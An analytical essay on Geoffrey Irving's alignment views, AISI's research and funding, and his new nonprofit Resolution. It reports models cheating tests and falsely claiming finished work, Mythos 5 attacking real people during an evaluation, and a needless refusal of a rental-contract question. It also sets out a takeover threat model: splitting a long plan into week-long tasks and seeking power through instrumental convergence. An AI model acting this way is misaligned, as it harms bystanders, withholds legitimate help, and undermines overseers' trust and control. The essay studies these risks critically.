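4. Behaviour could therefore change as models cross that line, and the existing evidence doesn't show in which direction.

The first step has the best support, and Irving's Go program is an example of it. That example does not show that the change must be sudden or come at human level. Irving calls the boundary fuzzy, and AI assistance could move it by making human judges stronger.

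For the later steps he drew on his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. His team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions and to avoid racist remarks, and it was fairly good at both. Then they trained it on some poetry. It still avoided racism when it answered questions, but this behaviour did not carry over to poetry, and it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Developers could fix that by changing the data, because anyone can recognise a racist poem, but they might never notice a similar problem in a task beyond human judgement.

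Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, disagreed when he and Irving worked together at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. They sketched the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Reed put a modern version of Amodei's case to Irving, which was that Sparrow was a weak model and a far more capable one would surely understand that a rule against racism covers poems.

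Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. This is a poor counterexample, because an overcautious refusal does little harm and may have come from a safeguard added to the model rather than from how the model itself generalises. He gives a better answer when he accepts that generalisation may improve with capability but argues that developers are relying on it too heavily. The two sides disagree about whether superhuman work will be as unfamiliar to future models as poetry was to Sparrow, and no experiment on present models can settle that.

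Reed also raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind. In Reed's paraphrase, developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. Taking over the world would take longer, so it would never be a viable strategy in training and models would not learn it. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because a long plan can be split into short tasks. A model that can do a week's work and correct its own errors might spend one week writing a three-year plan, then carry it out as about 150 week-long tasks.

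This reply shows how a model could acquire the ability to carry out a long plan, but not why training on short tasks would give it a long-term goal. Irving supposed that alignment had failed and that the model had such a goal. To explain why the model would then seek power, he relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any long-term goal. Since developers train models hard to pursue useful intermediate goals, he sees no natural point at which models would stop short of gathering power. He also allowed that weak long-term planning might protect us.

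### Correlated traits

Irving's main reason for hope is that traits in models are correlated. A person's opinion on one political issue often predicts their opinions on others, even when the issues have little to do with each other. Language models learn such patterns from human writing. Irving calls this *low-dimensional structure*, meaning that a few underlying traits account for many separate behaviours.

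In the best-known example of training on one behaviour changing others, researchers including Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code without saying that it was insecure, and the model also began to praise dictators. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had since found that training on good behaviour also improved behaviour more widely. If developers could keep the good traits together as a model grows, they would not need to specify everything they want. Irving said "we're not going to make it" if alignment requires writing down a superintelligence's goals exactly, because he thinks nobody will be able to do that in time.

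So Irving's hope, like Amodei's, depends on good behaviour generalising. But Irving wants to know when the correlations survive training, and there is hardly any theory about that. Heavy training can damage them. David Africa and colleagues at AISI found that training models to be consistent could accidentally make their written reasoning less legible, though a lighter kind of training avoided the problem. The structure must also change on the way to superintelligence, because models learned it from people. Sparrow shows that an expected correlation can be missing.

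### Errors that nobody can correct

Developers make mistakes with capabilities too, but they can usually fix them. Irving recalled that during the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one version reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself and then lost badly to a human. The team changed something and tried again. A capability failure produces a weak model, which people notice because it is not very useful. An alignment failure in a sufficiently capable model might leave nobody able to try again.

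Irving illustrated the difference by supposing that, at the level of superintelligence, capabilities and alignment each fail 20% of the time. A capabilities failure loses the developer a generation of models, while an alignment failure results in the model taking over the world. Irving did not extend the calculation to several generations, but if five generations each carried an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 20% was an illustration, not a forecast, and the total would be lower if the generations tended to succeed or fail together.

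Multiple safeguards on a single model add less protection when they tend to fail together. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that current safety techniques would not provide many "nines" of reliability, where one nine is 90% and two are 99%. Suppose each of five safeguards misses 20% of bad behaviour. If they fail independently, all five miss the same behaviour only 0.03% of the time. But developers train away the behaviour that their safeguards catch, so what remains is increasingly behaviour that all five miss for the same reason. In the extreme case, all five miss the same 20% and together catch no more than one would alone.

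AI developers hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-authored, argues that this could end in disaster even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. In the plan it examines, each generation of research agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate looks high enough, developers deploy the next generation and use it to assess the one after.

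Such an estimate involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a large one. Scientists have always made errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an ether carried light, and experiments eventually corrected them. In alignment, the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

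Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. The paper's evidence that models already cut corners on hard tasks comes from developers' reports. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those lapses were fairly easy to detect, so they show that models produce misleading work but not that such work would get past careful reviewers.

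Correct research can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, even if no paper contains a mistake of its own. Existing debate protocols do not handle this kind of shared uncertainty well.

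This argument also weakens the fourth claim of the debate sketch. Irving and his co-authors had hoped that alignment research could be a low-stakes use of AI, because sabotaging it would take many bad actions. But one overconfident safety assessment, even an honest one, could be enough to get a dangerous model released. Bowkis and colleagues propose to measure the problem by having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them.

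## The case for alignment research in government

When Irving left DeepMind for AISI, he thought he was setting technical safety work aside to advise policymakers. He came to value research outside the AI companies only after working at AISI.

### The argument in 2024

Irving explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technical approach still had milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the open problems for years. He was hopeful that researchers would find good solutions given enough time, but thought companies were unlikely to allow it. Most of their staff and leaders meant well, he wrote, but the market kept pushing them to put speed before caution. Governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, but they needed people who understood the technology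 to do so. These people were scarcer in policy work than in the companies' safety teams, especially at senior level, so he concluded that one more senior researcher would do more good at AISI than at a company.

This conclusion applies only at the margin, and Irving thought it would be bad if every safety researcher made the same move. He later told 80,000 Hours that his reasoning was based on diminishing returns. If, for example, a team's value grew with the square root of its size, the hundredth member of a company's safety team would add 0.05 units of value and the fifth member of a government team would add 0.24, nearly five times as much. This comparison assumes that the two teams' work is equally valuable, which depends on whether governments act on the advice they get.

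Irving also had a more personal reason for working in government. Safety work in a company makes AI safer, but it also speeds up AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped establish at OpenAI and DeepMind, is a likely example, since it makes chatbots better behaved and more useful. He thought the benefits often outweighed the harm, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At AISI he was confident that his work was good overall.

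### What government adds

Irving used to assume that most safety research fitted best inside AI companies, which have the largest models and the deepest access to them. He had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Reflections on AISI*, and he now calls that view "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do in a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But people who work there easily come to see such work as the research that matters. He partly blames "a dose of groupthink" for the narrow range of strategies that companies pursue.

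That is an argument for independence from AI companies, which a nonprofit can have too. But when Reed asked what AISI had offered that OpenAI and DeepMind had not, Irving named advantages that a nonprofit would also struggle to match. AISI is close to policymakers and works closely with national security agencies, which hold some of the information needed to judge the risks. Other governments also listen to it. When AISI presented its own findings alongside those of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, these governments paid more attention than they would have if the evaluators had come alone.

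On the other hand, government researchers are less free to speak, and Irving was more guarded in office than after he left.

Irving gives two examples of technical work that fed into policy. Within days of his arrival, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at an international summit in May 2024. More recently, the British and other governments took up AISI's results on Mythos, an Anthropic model. He adds that much more happens in private, though outsiders can't verify this. Both examples support having technical experts in government, but neither is alignment research.

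Better evidence came after he left, when AISI's directors sent the prime minister a warning in late November 2026, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, which is a judgement about alignment. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI, and AISI will publish proposed standards for them to discuss (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but no country has yet agreed to anything.

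AISI has also published alignment research that grew out of its testing. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An institute that tests models is well placed to study present ones in this way, but Irving's own agenda was mostly about future models.

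### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers, was meant to widen that agenda. Irving made the case for it in his October 2025 keynote at the Alignment Conference, which AISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI organised as part of the project. He estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years of work into alignment, as much as a company with 1,000 engineers does in a few years, and that most of it had gone into a handful of approaches.

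He then pointed to fields that a few ideas had transformed. Public-key cryptography depends on operations that are easy to do and hard to undo, such as multiplying two large primes. In complexity theory, the PCP theorem showed that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, each check catches the error at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million. Before the theorem, people might naturally have assumed that a checker had to read the whole proof.

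Irving hopes that alignment also depends on a few ideas, and that people from fields that have hardly looked at it have a good chance of finding them. But his examples are all cases where a breakthrough came, so they don't show how often breakthroughs happen. He acknowledged a real chance that none of the project's bets would work.

Outsiders also need well-posed problems. Irving urged alignment researchers to write problems in the language of each discipline and to state what each formal version leaves out. The question of which arguments are stable enough for prover-estimator debate is a good example, because a complexity theorist can work on it without having trained a language model.

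AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15m. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 were very promising, which left a funding gap of £13–17m. By February 2026 new partners had added £12m, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a total of £27m, or about £450,000 per project. Three of them show the range:

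- LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what designers gain by making a system forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might be able to steer training towards good outcomes, which is what Irving's Basinland would require.

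OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the project's funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders, so the project isn't financially independent of the industry. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading labs, which is close to Irving's argument.

In February AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expects to make other academic grants. This change is in line with Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and should do what others can't. The Alignment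 Project did use AISI's position to bring Canadian and Australian government bodies together with companies and philanthropists, but reviewing 800 applications also took up technical staff's time.

### The dispute over theory

Much of the work Irving wants to fund is theoretical, and Rohin Shah criticised such work at FAR.AI's March 2026 workshop. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Shah argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how companies train and deploy models. He thought theory was most useful when it addressed topics practitioners care about, made testable predictions, and offered concrete solutions that accounted for computing costs and the difficulty of implementation.

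Irving supports theoretical research mainly because nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence. Companies study their most advanced models, but researchers can also design small experiments that imitate a future obstacle, or describe the future system mathematically and work out what would follow. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any of this mathematical work because they have come to trust experiments after decades of success. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, since a computer can check a proof. He is encouraged by physics, where people can write a theory of steel beams without a theory of what atoms are made of.

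Shah's criteria are a fair test of this programme, and Irving's plans meet some of them. He wants a simple mathematical model of a system that learns from human text and then repeatedly trains on its own output. The model should reproduce effects researchers have already seen in real systems, such as a language model praising dictators after being trained on insecure code, which would be a testable prediction. Cost is a bigger difficulty, because Irving thinks the methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't.

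Automation doesn't remove Shah's worry either. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. Resolution's founders accept this in their launch post, where they write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that experiments could still add confidence even after a formal proof about a toy model.

### Slowing down

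Irving considers the work urgent because he forecasts that superintelligence is most likely two to three years away. Models are already strong on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as code that must pass tests. The timing depends on how soon they get good at fuzzier work, such as intuition and loose planning, and he doesn't think that improvement requires a sudden leap. Companies see where their models fall short, buy or generate data for those tasks, and train on it. As models improve at AI research, they can do more of this themselves, for example by turning a written record of someone's work into an exercise for another model.

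Reed objected that models might need ten years to get good at running a company or an election campaign, because learning to do so would take so much data. Irving said he hoped so. But he thought that planning skills learned in software partly carry over to other jobs, and that companies have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on the missing data. He conceded that he might think so because he is a researcher. He also knew of no public chart of progress on tasks without checkable answers, and his forecast depends heavily on what such a chart would show. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a similar feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more AI research, but gives reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

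He wants governments to build defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, which any country can do alone. He also wants them to arrange temporary pauses before companies train especially dangerous models, and to try for a longer slowdown by treaty. A pause of a few months would let companies use safer training methods even if those methods were two to ten times slower, which is hard to do while they are competing. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic, but it still describes models as not becoming aligned enough, as they become more capable, to match the higher stakes.

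Irving thinks a slowdown should already have begun. When Reed asked whether one company should start one alone, Irving thought that would be hard, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough: the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. If one company went first, the others might be easier to persuade. Negotiations are easier to imagine with so few people, but each of them answers to investors, voters or colleagues and worries about rivals. Irving also thinks a treaty would need monitoring, audits and inspections, which would involve far more than ten people.

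Reed then asked how anyone could be sure that Chinese companies were slowing down as much as American ones. Irving replied that the measures would not affect everyone equally and that people would have to accept that. He had no settled view on whether to restrict research, chips or the release of models. Irving largely conceded the objection, because a government that expects to lose more than its rivals, or to be cheated, has a good reason not to sign an agreement.

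Irving had a better answer on the economic cost of a slowdown. He believes current models are badly underused, and that people would keep finding better ways to use them even if training stopped for ten years. Reed pointed out that the benefits were not yet visible in growth statistics. Irving's evidence was mostly his own experience and what he had read about other people's, especially in programming. He accepted that a slowdown would mean giving up real benefits, since stronger models can do more, but he preferred to have more time for safety.

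Some of the people whose agreement he would need have moved towards his position. In June, Isidore (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* that Anthropic thought the industry needed a "brake pedal". In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in November and planned to call OpenAI's Sam Altman. But Burnham's four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none limits how fast companies may develop AI.

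### Access and staff

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their newest models, and other governments can interfere with its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how, in September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A longer break would have little effect on work on a proof about debate, but it could make an investigation like the one into Mythos 5 impossible. Nonprofits have a similar problem. Resolution's founders expect that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models without expensive security, or may not be free to decide who gets access.

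Senior researchers are also hard to recruit. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people, who sometimes need advice from more experienced colleagues. In October 2026 AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a call for expressions of interest in the post of Research Director and a vacancy for someone to lead an alignment workstream on the risks of AI agents. An institute may advertise such posts at any time, but the founding of Resolution has certainly added to the difficulty. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left AISI's alignment team to found it with Irving, and more of their colleagues joined them. If senior people near policy are as scarce as Irving argued in 2024, these departures were a real loss to the government.

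Irving left because his partner was better off in the United States, and he says his reasons for joining AISI still hold. His departure is therefore poor evidence against working in government. Family reasons explain why he moved to the Bay Area but not why he chose a nonprofit, since the big AI companies are there too. That choice fits his revised view of independent research.

### Resolution

Resolution keeps much of the agenda of AISI's alignment team, including scalable oversight, complexity theory and making many different bets. Its other founders come from Timaeus, a research group that applies *singular learning theory* to alignment. This mathematical theory describes learning in models where many different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. The founders hope to use it to work out when in training to intervene, and to use scalable oversight to work out which behaviour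 to aim for.

The biggest change is in the plan for getting more work done. At AISI, Irving's team tried to bring more people into the field. Resolution plans to have 40–80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI systems that prove theorems and run experiments, although Irving has co-written a warning about how automated alignment research could fail. Resolution will not do large training runs.

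In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160m grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. $108m is guaranteed, and the other $52m depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The full amount is more than four times the size of AISI's fund, the Alignment Project, and Coefficient agreed to it in six weeks. AISI took about seven months from launching its fund to announcing grants, though it had hundreds of applications to compare. A small part of Resolution's money will go to outside researchers. Resolution is independent of companies and governments, but it depends heavily on Coefficient, its only funder for now.

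The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because "we might need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment, which would be easier from outside. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that this was badly put. He said they should publish obstacles as they find them and celebrate them as much as successes, as complexity theorists do. But they will have to persuade governments from outside, as METR and Apollo do, without the attention he said AISI could get.
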